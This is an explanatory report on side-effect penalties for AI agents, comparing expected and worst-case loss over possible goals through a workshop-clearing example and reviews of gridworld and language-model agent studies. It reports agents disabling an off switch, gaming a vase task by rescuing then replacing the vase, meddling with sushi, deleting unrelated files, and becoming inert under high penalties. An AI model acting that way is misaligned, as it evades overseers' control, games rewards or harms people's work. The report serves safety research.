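# Expected versus worst-case loss over possible goals in side-effect penalties

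## What a side-effect penalty over possible goals measures

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when its work damages things outside its task. Researchers in AI safety proposed such penalties because designers can usually write down what an agent should achieve but can rarely list everything it should leave alone. One family of penalties measures damage by what other people can still do afterwards in the same place. The agent seldom has information about what those people want, so it uses a list of possible goals that another person or agent might want to achieve during or after its work. It then has to combine the losses to all these goals into one number. The *expected loss* is the average of the losses, each weighted by the probability of its goal. The *worst-case loss* is the largest loss to any goal with a probability above zero. An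 agent can behave quite differently depending on which of the two it minimises.

The usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next room will contain something else, so the paper suggested a general penalty on changes to the environment. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect under this definition because the robot can go around it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the omelette requires it.

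Krakovna also explained that the vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it later. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase would be harmless. How bad a side effect is therefore depends on what people want. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that still has the screwdriver when it finishes its job, which doesn't interfere with that job but hinders everyone else who needs a screwdriver.

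Language-model agents now produce the same failure in ordinary office work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 models and reports that in 15.2% of 2,211 runs the agent completed the task but also took an unauthorised action. That benchmark checks for violations its designers specified beforehand, whereas a penalty over possible goals is meant for the harder situation in which nobody has specified them.

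### State, policy, reward and value

Most of the formal work models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the surroundings at one moment. When the agent takes an action, the state changes, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows that policy. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

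The same method applies to someone else's goal. If a hypothetical user is rewarded for reaching a goal and follows the best available policy, the value of the current state is the goal's *attainable value*, or how well someone can still achieve it from here. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version, in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. In a world without randomness, a goal *n* steps away then has an attainable value equal to the discount factor raised to the power *n*. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and about 0.61 for a goal 50 steps away. If using a vase is a goal 10 steps away, and the vase breaks and takes 40 extra steps to mend, the goal's attainable value drops from 0.90 to 0.61. If nobody can mend the vase, the value drops to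 0.

### From a list of goals to one penalty

The designer starts with a finite set of possible goals and gives each a probability. These probabilities form the *goal distribution*. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) represents it as a set of possible value functions with a probability for each. The functions may belong to several agents or to a single agent whose wishes are unknown.

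Next comes the *baseline*, the state or course of events against which the designer measures harm, often whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. The *loss to a goal* is the fall in its attainable value compared with the baseline, and it never goes below zero:

loss(goal, plan) = max(0, value of the goal under the baseline − value of the goal after the plan)

This gives one loss per goal. A rule then combines them into a single figure, and the *penalty weight*, written λ, sets how much that figure counts against the task:

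**score(plan) = task reward(plan) − λ × combined loss(plan)**

The agent picks the plan with the highest score. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set out the general template for this score, which is task reward minus a weight times the deviation from a baseline state. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, taking the outcome of an action minus a weight times its rate of harm relative to a reference action.

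The 2018 paper also gave a general formula for the deviation, a weighted sum over sources of value, without much discussion of why the losses should be added. If the weights are probabilities, the sum is an average. Klassen and colleagues also add the losses. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross oil. With all weights set to 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3 because it puts three of the animals' goals out of reach, while a plan that cleans up some of the oil scores 1. Adding is a natural choice, but *Be Considerate* lists an alternative that uses only the possible value function with the lowest value. The term "combined loss" in the formula above does not specify how the losses are combined.

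The penalty weight determines how large a benefit must be to justify a side effect. A flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the benefit. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small gain from walking through it, while the penalty for breaking eggs stays below the large gain from cooking. Finding that weight is hard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The weight may also have to convert units, since loss and task reward aren't necessarily measured on the same scale.

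In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found a sharp threshold in the weight, λ, of attainable utility preservation, their penalty on changes in the value of randomly drawn goals. Finishing the task gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every other goal's value to zero. After their scaling, finishing therefore scored 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by trying weights from 0.1 to 300 and keeping whichever gave the best behaviour on a measure hidden from the agent, but a designer outside the laboratory has no such measure.

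A recent trial with language models shows a milder form of the trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for a team that asked, which sometimes harmed an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the safety came from helping less.

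### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the initial state, the room as the agent found it. It works well if only the agent causes changes. Otherwise, the agent is penalized for changes that other people or natural processes cause, and it can lower its penalty by preventing them. Klassen and colleagues recall that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called a penalty on distance from the initial state "very naive" for this reason.

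In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested the point in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which a simple learning agent moves. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square, and the agent can take the dish off the belt without taking any extra steps. Under the initial-state baseline, agents with a penalty for lost options removed the dish, because once it is eaten it can't be used for anything else. Under an inaction baseline, which compares the actual state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start, the agents let the customer eat. The dish is eaten in both cases, so the agent receives no penalty for its loss.

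Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems. In another of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Several of the penalised agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that single step removes this incentive, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses that stepwise version. Krakovna and colleagues had argued against it by 2020. In their counterexample, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase indoors. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to go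 back and shut the door.

What counts as doing nothing also depends on the system. For a cleaning robot, it means standing still. For a system driving a car on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues note, it probably means a crash, which makes inaction a poor baseline for judging harm. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that inaction is easy to define in toy environments but much harder to define in the real world. All the results below about averages and maxima assume a sensible baseline.

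### Level, loss and absolute change

An agent's objective can include attainable value as a level, a loss or an absolute change, and papers that sound alike often differ in which they use. Suppose a robot tidies a shared kitchen. Cooking a meal becomes easier, so its attainable value rises from 50 to 80, while finishing yesterday's leftovers becomes slightly harder, so its attainable value falls from 10 to 8. Ignoring probabilities, the sum over both goals rises from 60 to 88. An agent rewarded for the level therefore gains 28 by tidying, while one penalized for losses incurs a penalty of 2 and one penalized for absolute change incurs a penalty of 32.

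Rewarding the level makes an agent helpful, which is one of the aims of *Be Considerate*, but it also makes the agent meddle. Krakovna and colleagues ran the sushi test again in 2020 with agents that were rewarded for the attainable value of possible future tasks. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with an inaction baseline. Agents that estimated the values with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline. These tests also used small gridworlds, so the results show that the incentive to meddle exists but are weak evidence of how strong it would be elsewhere.

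*Be Considerate* has a second formula that counts each goal's value only up to its value in the initial state, so improvements bring no reward. With the initial state as baseline, this is equivalent to penalizing losses, because the loss is the baseline value minus the capped value, and the agent's actions don't change the baseline value. The equivalence holds for a weighted sum but not for a worst case. For example, if one goal has an attainable value of 2 before and after the agent acts, and the agent lowers another goal's value from 100 to 10, the lowest value is 2 with or without the damage, while the largest loss rises from 0 to 90. A worst-case rule based on values would not penalize this harm, which is why the worst-case loss uses falls from a baseline.

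Cutting off each loss at zero also stops an agent from offsetting damage to one goal with benefits to another. Within a single goal, the agent can still do some harm and make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge.

Turner and colleagues chose absolute change because of shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off. An agent that hides in the factory keeps its ability to pursue all sorts of goals, so its attainable values rise compared with the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on absolute change would. The 2018 experiments support this in a gridworld with an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in value disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute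 form. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an industrial system that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide, which such a penalty would discourage.

The shutdown argument concerns the agent's own abilities. When the goals belong to other people and the concern is damage to them, a loss is the more natural measure, because people have no reason to complain if, for example, a kitchen becomes easier to cook in.

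### A workshop overnight

In an invented example, a robot has to clear a shared workshop overnight without knowing who will use the room in the morning or what for. It can clear quickly, clear carefully or do nothing. The example is plausible. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, attributes 22.9% of the entries in its breakdown of harmful triggers to requests for a clean or tidy result, which pushed agents into destructive deletion.

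| | Probability | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task reward** | – | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **Loss to each possible goal** | | | | |
| Use the bench | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find tools in place | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use the offcuts | 0.089 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Finish a one-off prototype left on the floor | 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Photograph the room exactly as it was left | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

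The example and its numbers are invented for this report. Losses and task rewards are in the same units, and the penalty weight is 1 unless stated otherwise, so one point of combined loss cancels one point of reward. Nobody else enters at night and nothing moves by itself, so the inaction baseline is the same as the initial state. The robot commits to one plan for the whole night and cannot ask anyone questions.

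Quick and careful clearing differ in only two rows. Careful clearing earns 2 points less, and it sets the prototype aside with minor disturbance, whereas quick clearing sweeps it into the scrap. Both ruin the photographer's picture, which needs everything in the room left where it is, perhaps because an insurer wants a record of the room or an artist likes the mess. The robot can protect that goal only by leaving the workshop uncleared, and the goal has a one in a thousand chance of being the real one.

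Which plan should the robot choose, and which rule for combining the losses chooses it?

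## Expected loss and the sacrifice of rare goals

A robot that minimises expected loss clears the workshop quickly and destroys the prototype. The quantity it minimises is:

**expected loss(plan) = sum over all goals of probability(goal) × loss(goal, plan)**

Under quick clearing, the tools contribute 0.30 × 1 = 0.3, the offcuts 0.089 × 2 = 0.178, the prototype 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the photograph 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, for an expected loss of 1.578. Careful clearing changes only the prototype's contribution, from 1 to 0.05, which lowers the expected loss to 0.628.

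| | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 1.578 | 0.628 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty weight of 1 | 8.42 | 7.37 | 0 |

The robot's calculation includes the prototype, which accounts for 63% of the expected loss of quick clearing. In the one case in a hundred where somebody wants to finish the prototype, careful clearing would prevent 95 points of loss, an average of 0.95 points across all cases. But it always reduces task reward by 2 points, so the robot clears quickly.

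### When the agent gives up a goal

Take two plans that differ only in their task reward and in what they do to one goal. The *avoidable loss* is the extra loss to that goal under the more rewarding plan, which is 100 − 5 = 95 for the prototype. An agent that minimises expected loss gives up the goal when

**penalty weight × probability × avoidable loss < task reward gained**

In the workshop, the left side is 1 × 0.01 × 95 = 0.95 and the right side is 2. Careful clearing scores higher only if the prototype goal's probability exceeds 2 ÷ 95, or about 0.021, or if the penalty weight exceeds 2 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1. The extra probability has to come from goals that both plans affect equally, such as using the bench. Probability and loss matter only through their product. With a weight of 1 and 2 points of reward at stake, the robot protects a goal with a probability of 0.01 if the avoidable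 loss is above 200, and a one-in-a-million goal if the avoidable loss is above 2 million.

Raising the penalty weight can protect the prototype, but it also raises the penalty for small, common losses. At a weight of 3, careful clearing scores 6.12 and quick clearing 5.27, so the prototype survives. Above about 12.7, careful clearing scores less than zero and the robot does nothing. Moved tools and missing offcuts account for 76% of the penalty on careful clearing, so the robot stops working mainly to spare people minor annoyances.

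The designer can choose any weight between 2.1 and 12.7, but this range can vanish. If the prototype goal had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, with the difference added to the bench goal, quick clearing would win at every weight up to about 14.7, and above that the robot would do nothing. Careful clearing would overtake quick clearing only at a weight of about 21, where both score below zero. No weight would make the robot clear the room and keep the prototype. This is a simple case of the jump that Lindner and colleagues warned about.

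### The mail-room key

An experiment that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues published in 2022 shows the same trade-off in a learning agent. The gridworld has a locked mail room and one key. The agent fetches the key, collects a package and then has to leave the key at one of three storage points. Five other agents are equally likely to want a package later. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2 and all five can enter the common area. Each step costs the agent 1 point. When it finishes, it receives the penalty weight (the paper calls this a caring coefficient) multiplied by the probability that the next agent can get the key.

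With a weight of 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, the nearest place, where 40% of the possible later agents could reach it. With a weight of 5, it left the key in Room 2, where 80% could reach it. The agent walked to the distant common area, where all of them could reach the key, only when the weight was 25.

The fifth agent is shut out completely at the two lower weights. Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area helps only that agent, whose probability is 0.2, so the move is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 point at a weight of 5 and 5 points at a weight of 25. If we ignore discounting, the detour must therefore have added between 1 and 5 steps. If the fifth agent's probability had been 0.01, the same detour would have required a weight twenty times as high. This is one small experiment, and a probability of 0.2 is hardly rare, but the agent behaved as the condition above predicts.

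A high weight caused a different problem in another of the paper's gridworlds, where two agents make boxes one after the other and share a factory key. When the first agent gave any weight to the second, it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all. At higher weights it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, and this extra work reduced its own reward so much that the average reward of the two agents fell.

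### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known side-effect penalties are averages of this kind. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that stand in for whatever people may want later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward for an action as

**AUP reward = task reward − λ × average over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|**

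Here Q(action) is the expected total reward for an auxiliary goal if the agent takes the action and then follows the best policy for that goal. Every auxiliary goal has the same weight. The bars mark an absolute value, so gains count as well as losses. The 2019 version divided the summed changes by the summed attainable values, which gives the average change as a fraction of the average attainable value.

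Turner and colleagues tested the 2019 version in five gridworlds, each with one tempting mistake. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet from reaching a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 random functions that gave every state a reward between 0 and 1. An ordinary agent made the first three mistakes. An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings made none, and a version that penalised only falls in value disabled the off switch but avoided the other four mistakes.

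Random goals contain no information about crates or people. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, it would probably take an enormous number of random goals to find one that happened to protect the crate, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues concluded that these values tend to rise and fall together.

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of worlds with billions of states, much larger than those in earlier tests. The agent builds or removes patterns of living cells and may wreck other patterns nearby. A neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration supplied a single auxiliary goal. On the three building tasks, AUP agents caused 28%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent. They earned more task reward than the ordinary agent on the first and third tasks and less on the second. On the removal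 task, they earned about the same reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects. At high penalty weights, the agents stopped moving.

Averaging over four or eight auxiliary goals did worse in SafeLife than using a single goal, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The success with one goal isn't evidence for averaging either, because the average loss over one goal equals the largest loss.

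### The future-task method

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived an average from a simple story. The agent finishes its current task and then receives another one in the same surroundings, without anyone resetting them. It doesn't know what the next task will be, so it earns an additional reward for the average attainable value of the possible tasks:

**additional reward(state) = β × D × sum over tasks of F(task) × V(task, state)**

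F is the probability of a task, V is its attainable value, and β is the weight on future tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends. Until then, D is 1 minus the discount factor, because Krakovna and colleagues treat the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step. They gave every possible goal state the same probability and chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its task.

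With a baseline added, two hypothetical agents set out for the same goal, one from the actual state and one from the state that the baseline would have produced. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so the slower agent determines the value. Making a goal slower to reach than it is from the baseline state lowers its value, but making it faster to reach earns nothing extra. In a world without randomness, V is the smaller of the two attainable values, and maximising its average is the same as minimising expected loss. Minimising relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, also minimises an expected loss, because the penalty averages the reduction in reachability across all states.

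The 2020 experiments compared this method with a reversibility reward, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This is a future-task reward with only one possible task. It works if the agent can avoid irreversible actions, and both methods kept the agent from breaking a vase. In a second gridworld, the agent had to move a box and couldn't restore the starting state whichever way it pushed. The reversibility agent lost its whole reward for reversibility either way, so it took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner. The future-task agent pushed the box sideways, which kept more tasks possible. In a third gridworld, where the agent collected two coins among two boxes, it averaged 2 side effects per episode with the reversibility reward and 0 with the future-task reward.

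These results required exact values for every pair of states, and the exact method ran out of memory in a world with three coins and three boxes. In that world, agents that estimated the values with a small neural network caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for agents without any additional reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later tested a version of the method, without a baseline, in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, cooking with peanuts contaminated the kitchen, and the next cook was allergic and needed it disinfected. The future-task agent took one step to clean up, which would have been enough if it had been the next cook, but it left the allergic cook's task impossible. Because the method measures future tasks by what the acting agent itself could do, the loss to the allergic cook was missing before any averaging took place. An agent that used the next cook's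 own value function took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

### Why these tests say little about rare goals

In nearly all of these experiments, the damage harms many goals at once. A box in a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so even an average with equal weights shows a large loss. Likewise, five random goals can protect a crate because many goals depend on it. The workshop prototype, however, matters to only one goal in the list.

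Sampling makes the difference larger. If the robot drew 30 goals at random from the workshop's distribution and averaged over those, it would miss the prototype goal about 74% of the time and clear quickly. In the other draws, the goal would have a share of at least one in thirty, or 0.033, above the threshold of 0.021, and the robot would clear carefully, so the prototype's survival would depend on the draw. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 are therefore decent evidence, within small artificial worlds, that an average protects what many goals rely on, but they hardly test what it does to a goal whose needs no other goal shares.

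### Gains that hide a loss

An agent can also sacrifice a goal when it has no task reward to gain. This happens when its objective includes the level of attainable value for each goal, so that benefits to common goals offset harm to a rare one.

Suppose that quick clearing frees the floor beside the bench and raises the attainable value of using the bench by 3 points. Careful clearing does not, because the prototype still takes up the space. The average attainable value then changes by 0.60 × 3 − 1.578 = +0.222 under quick clearing and by −0.628 under careful clearing. A robot without any task would sweep the room and destroy the prototype to help the people who probably want the bench. With task rewards included, quick clearing scores 10 + 0.222λ and careful clearing 8 − 0.628λ, so raising the weight λ increases quick clearing's lead.

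Krakovna and colleagues described a similar case in 2018 for *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, it saves the sushi but destroys the vase. The agent's empowerment may not change, and in that case a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the broken vase.

The remedy is the cap that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put on each goal's value, which gives a clipped average:

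**clipped average = sum over goals of probability(goal) × the smaller of (value after the plan, value at the start)**

The robot no longer gets credit for the bench's extra 3 points, the expected losses are again 1.578 and 0.628, and a robot without a task leaves the room as it is. The order of the steps matters because if the robot averaged first and compared only the two averages with the baseline, quick clearing would look like an improvement and incur no penalty. AUP also prevents gains from offsetting losses, since it adds every gain to the penalty.

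Clipping removes a motive to help. In the kitchen experiments, an agent with the unclipped average spent one step turning on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps. With the clipped average, it would have had no reason to.

Clipping also does not change the original trade-off between loss and task reward. With a weight of 1, the robot in the workshop table still clears quickly, even though the table includes only losses.

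### The case for averaging

The best argument for the average starts from the agent's ignorance of its true goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that acts for some time before a person reveals the goal, and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The problem is how the agent should act before the goal is revealed to maximize expected reward.

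The agent's total reward is what it collects before the true goal is revealed plus the attainable value of that goal from the state it has reached by then. The agent doesn't know the true goal in advance, so it takes the expectation of both parts over the goal distribution. The expectation of the second part is the average attainable value, weighted by the probability of each goal. Averaging therefore follows from maximising expected reward, and combining the goals differently would generally lower that expected reward.

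Turner and colleagues also rewrote the result as a penalty. If the person reveals the goal with probability *p* at each step, the agent should maximise its average reward minus *p*/(1 − *p*) times the average shortfall in attainable value against a baseline. The chance of a revelation therefore determines the penalty weight, which is 1 if that chance is one half and about 0.11 if it is one tenth. If a designer raises the weight further to save a rare goal, the result no longer justifies averaging over goals.

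On this view, a catastrophic loss already counts in full. If the loss from destroying the prototype were 300 instead of 100, the expected avoidable loss would be 2.95, and the robot would clear carefully at a weight of 1. With the numbers in the table, a thousand nights of quick clearing earn 2,000 extra points and destroy about ten wanted prototypes, for a total avoidable loss of 950. Someone who still wants to save the prototype has to say which number is wrong, or argue that other people's convenience can't make up for one person's loss.

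Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in two of the 2019 gridworlds, one with a crate and one with a pacing person. They let agents act for 10 steps, then revealed one of 1,000 random goals that the agents had never seen, and calculated how well the best policy could still do. AUP beat an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals in the crate world, but on only 49% in the world with the pacing person. In that second world, the median difference was slightly against AUP (−0.03), but the mean was +1.22 because AUP did much better on some goals. They could not explain why the two worlds differed. The second result illustrates the defence well, because it shows how a minority of high-stakes goals can determine an average.

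However, the shortfall in the 2022 derivation can be negative, so gains to some goals cancel losses to others. The derivation therefore supports an average of levels, which would let the bench users' gain offset the loss of the prototype. Ignoring gains needs a separate reason, such as the view that an agent should first do no harm. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive any existing penalty from their theory, and they call the choice of baseline and of which changes to count "more of an art than a science". They also tried AUP without the absolute value, so that rises and falls could cancel, and the agents behaved exactly as before. They tested this in only two small gridworlds, so the result doesn't show how often such cancelling matters elsewhere.

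### Missing importance and uncertain probabilities

The defence depends on measuring the size of each loss correctly, and many penalties discard that information. In the future-task method, reaching any goal is worth 1, so the loss on any goal is at most 1. Krakovna and colleagues expected such simple goals to cover most of what matters, because complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact also preserves the ability to do any task that needs both. This addresses the worry about complexity, but the method still gives no extra weight to a vase that is an heirloom rather than a souvenir.

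Suppose the robot in the workshop records only whether each goal is still possible. Both ways of clearing the room move the tools, throw out the offcuts and spoil the photograph, so the goals that depend on them each lose 1 point. Only quick clearing also makes the prototype impossible to finish. The expected loss is now 0.400 for quick clearing and 0.390 for careful clearing. Careful clearing scores higher than quick clearing only at penalty weights above 200, but the robot does nothing at weights above 25. No weight makes it clear the room carefully, although any weight between 2.1 and 12.7 did with the original losses.

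The weights on the goals could also reflect how much each goal matters. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues noted that people often care much more about some states than others and suggested learning weights from human feedback, but they left this for future work. Giving the prototype a weight of 1 instead of 0.01 could make up for the missing factor of 100. But the weights would then no longer be probabilities, and somebody would have to supply them, even though the penalty was meant to avoid the need to list what matters. AUP's random goals have a similar limitation, because their rewards all lie between 0 and 1 and the designer cannot mark any of the goals as especially important.

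Expected loss also depends on the probability assigned to each goal. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the goal distribution is hard to specify in practice, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with an inaccurate one may cause harm or fail to accommodate others. Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate because the agent rarely sees the events they describe. In the workshop, the robot's decision changes between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.021, so an error by a factor of about two is enough to lose the prototype. If the true probability were 0.021 and the robot tried to learn it by watching who came in each morning, there would be a 12% chance that a hundred mornings passed without anyone wanting to finish a prototype. A robot that used the observed frequency would then set the probability to zero.

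A goal missing from the list also has a probability of zero, so its loss doesn't affect the average, however large that loss is. Turner and colleagues argued in 2019 that the list doesn't need to include the true goal, because an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the true one as well. This is plausible for a crate or a clean factory floor, but it helps less with the prototype, because no other goal in the workshop depends on it.

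## Worst-case loss and the agent that does nothing

A designer who wants the prototype to survive, even if hardly anyone would come back for it, can replace the average with a maximum. The penalty then depends only on the goal that loses the most:

**worst-case loss(plan) = largest loss(goal, plan) over all goals with a probability above zero**

Suppose for now that nobody could want to photograph the workshop, which leaves four goals on the list. Quick clearing has a worst-case loss of 100 and careful clearing has one of 5, both under the prototype goal. With a penalty weight of 1, quick clearing scores −90, careful clearing scores 3 and doing nothing scores 0. The robot therefore clears carefully, as it does at every weight between about 0.021 and 1.6. This range is the same whether the prototype goal has a probability of 0.01 or one in a million. The averaging robot had no suitable weight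 left once that probability fell to 0.001.

### What the maximum guarantees

With worst-case loss, the designer has to decide which goals belong on the list but not how likely each one is. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a plan with a worst-case loss of 5 has an expected loss of at most 5 under any goal distribution on the same list. The twofold error in a probability, which was enough to get the prototype destroyed under expected loss, does not change the worst-case loss.

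The rule also limits the harm to each goal. Doing nothing scores 0, so the robot never chooses a plan with a negative score, and therefore

**worst-case loss of the chosen plan ≤ task reward of that plan ÷ penalty weight**

With a reward of at most 10 and a weight of 1, a penalty on the worst-case loss ensures that no listed goal loses more than 10 points. A penalty on the average loss limits only each goal's probability multiplied by its loss, so a goal with a probability of 0.01 could lose up to 1,000 points, and one with a probability of 0.001 could lose up to 10,000. In the 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent might consider the worst case to avoid "rare disastrous outcomes".

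In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted to guard against a very capable AI that might find a gap in any list of prohibitions. One of their penalties compares the world where the AI is switched on with the world where it never was. It takes a large set of utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and penalises the largest expected change in any of them. The set should contain roughly everything people may care about, plus extra functions in case the designers have missed something. Another penalty uses a maximum over combinations of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each added variable should make a loophole harder to find, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

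In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. They argue that overestimating impact is acceptable because it only restricts the agent more than necessary, so that the agent loses some of its capabilities. In the workshop example, the agent loses all of them once the photographer is back on the list.

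### The inertness argument

Both ways of clearing the room ruin the photograph, for a loss of 100. Their worst-case losses are now equal:

| | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Worst-case loss | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty weight of 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty weight of 0.09 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty weight of 1 | −90 | −92 | 0 |

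Penalizing the worst-case loss was supposed to save the prototype, but it does so only when the weight is above 0.1 and the robot does nothing. Below 0.1, the robot clears quickly and destroys the prototype. It never clears carefully, because careful clearing has the same penalty as quick clearing and earns 2 points less.

The general result needs three assumptions. Doing nothing earns no task reward and causes no loss. Every other plan causes a loss of at least *L* to at least one goal on the list, where *L* is above zero. No plan earns a task reward above *R*. Then:

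1. The worst-case loss of every plan other than doing nothing is at least *L*, because a maximum is at least as large as each number it covers.
2. With a penalty weight of λ, every such plan scores at most *R* − λ*L*.
3. Doing nothing scores 0.
4. If λ is greater than *R* ÷ *L*, then *R* − λ*L* is negative and doing nothing has the highest score.

The agent then does nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the probabilities of the harmed goals, and different plans may harm different goals. In the workshop, *R* is 10 and *L* is 100, so the threshold is 0.1.

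If *L* is also the largest possible loss for any goal, every active plan has a worst-case loss of exactly *L*. The penalty is then the same for every active plan, so the agent ranks them by task reward alone. It follows the most rewarding plan when the penalty weight is low and does nothing when the weight is high.

Averaging over goals can also make an agent do nothing, since doing nothing has an expected loss of zero. The two rules differ in how much an improbable goal contributes. Adding the photographer's goal, which has a probability of one in a thousand, lowers the highest penalty weight at which the robot still works from 15.2 to 12.7 under the average and from 1.6 to 0.1 under the maximum.

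### From doing nothing to doing damage

The equal penalties also make the active robot more dangerous. At a weight of 0.05, the robot has already accepted a worst-case loss of 100, so it can do up to 100 points of damage to each other goal without further penalty. Suppose it could earn 10.1 points instead of 10 by throwing out everyone's tools, which would raise the loss to the tools goal from 1 to 100. Its score would rise from 5 to 5.1. A penalty based on expected loss would count this act, which adds 29.7 points to that loss.

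This makes it risky to find the weight by trial. Like Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein warn about lowering a very large weight step by step. A designer might take a million harmless steps and then, with the next one, skip the safe range and produce dangerous behaviour. This is certain to happen in the workshop, because no weights lie between those that make the agent do nothing and those that let it destroy the prototype.

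Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a safe range exists for powerful systems. People who see that the AI has done something may report and discuss it, which might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Any visible act would then have a large impact on something, and the AI could avoid a large impact only by doing nothing.

Their remedy is to exempt the effect the designer wants. For example, the penalty could ignore the content of the message the AI sends but still cover every other way the AI might influence the world. The penalty would then give no protection against harm from the message's content.

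A more elaborate version uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI computes one coordinate and is penalized only for the effects it would have if the other were switched off. With only one correct coordinate, the laser would miss, so each AI counts as low-impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme depends on neither AI finding out that the other is active. Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to fail with robots that can move around and see each other.

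### How many goals are on the list

The argument holds only if every useful plan badly harms some listed goal. That depends on how varied the list is and how easily people can undo the agent's changes.

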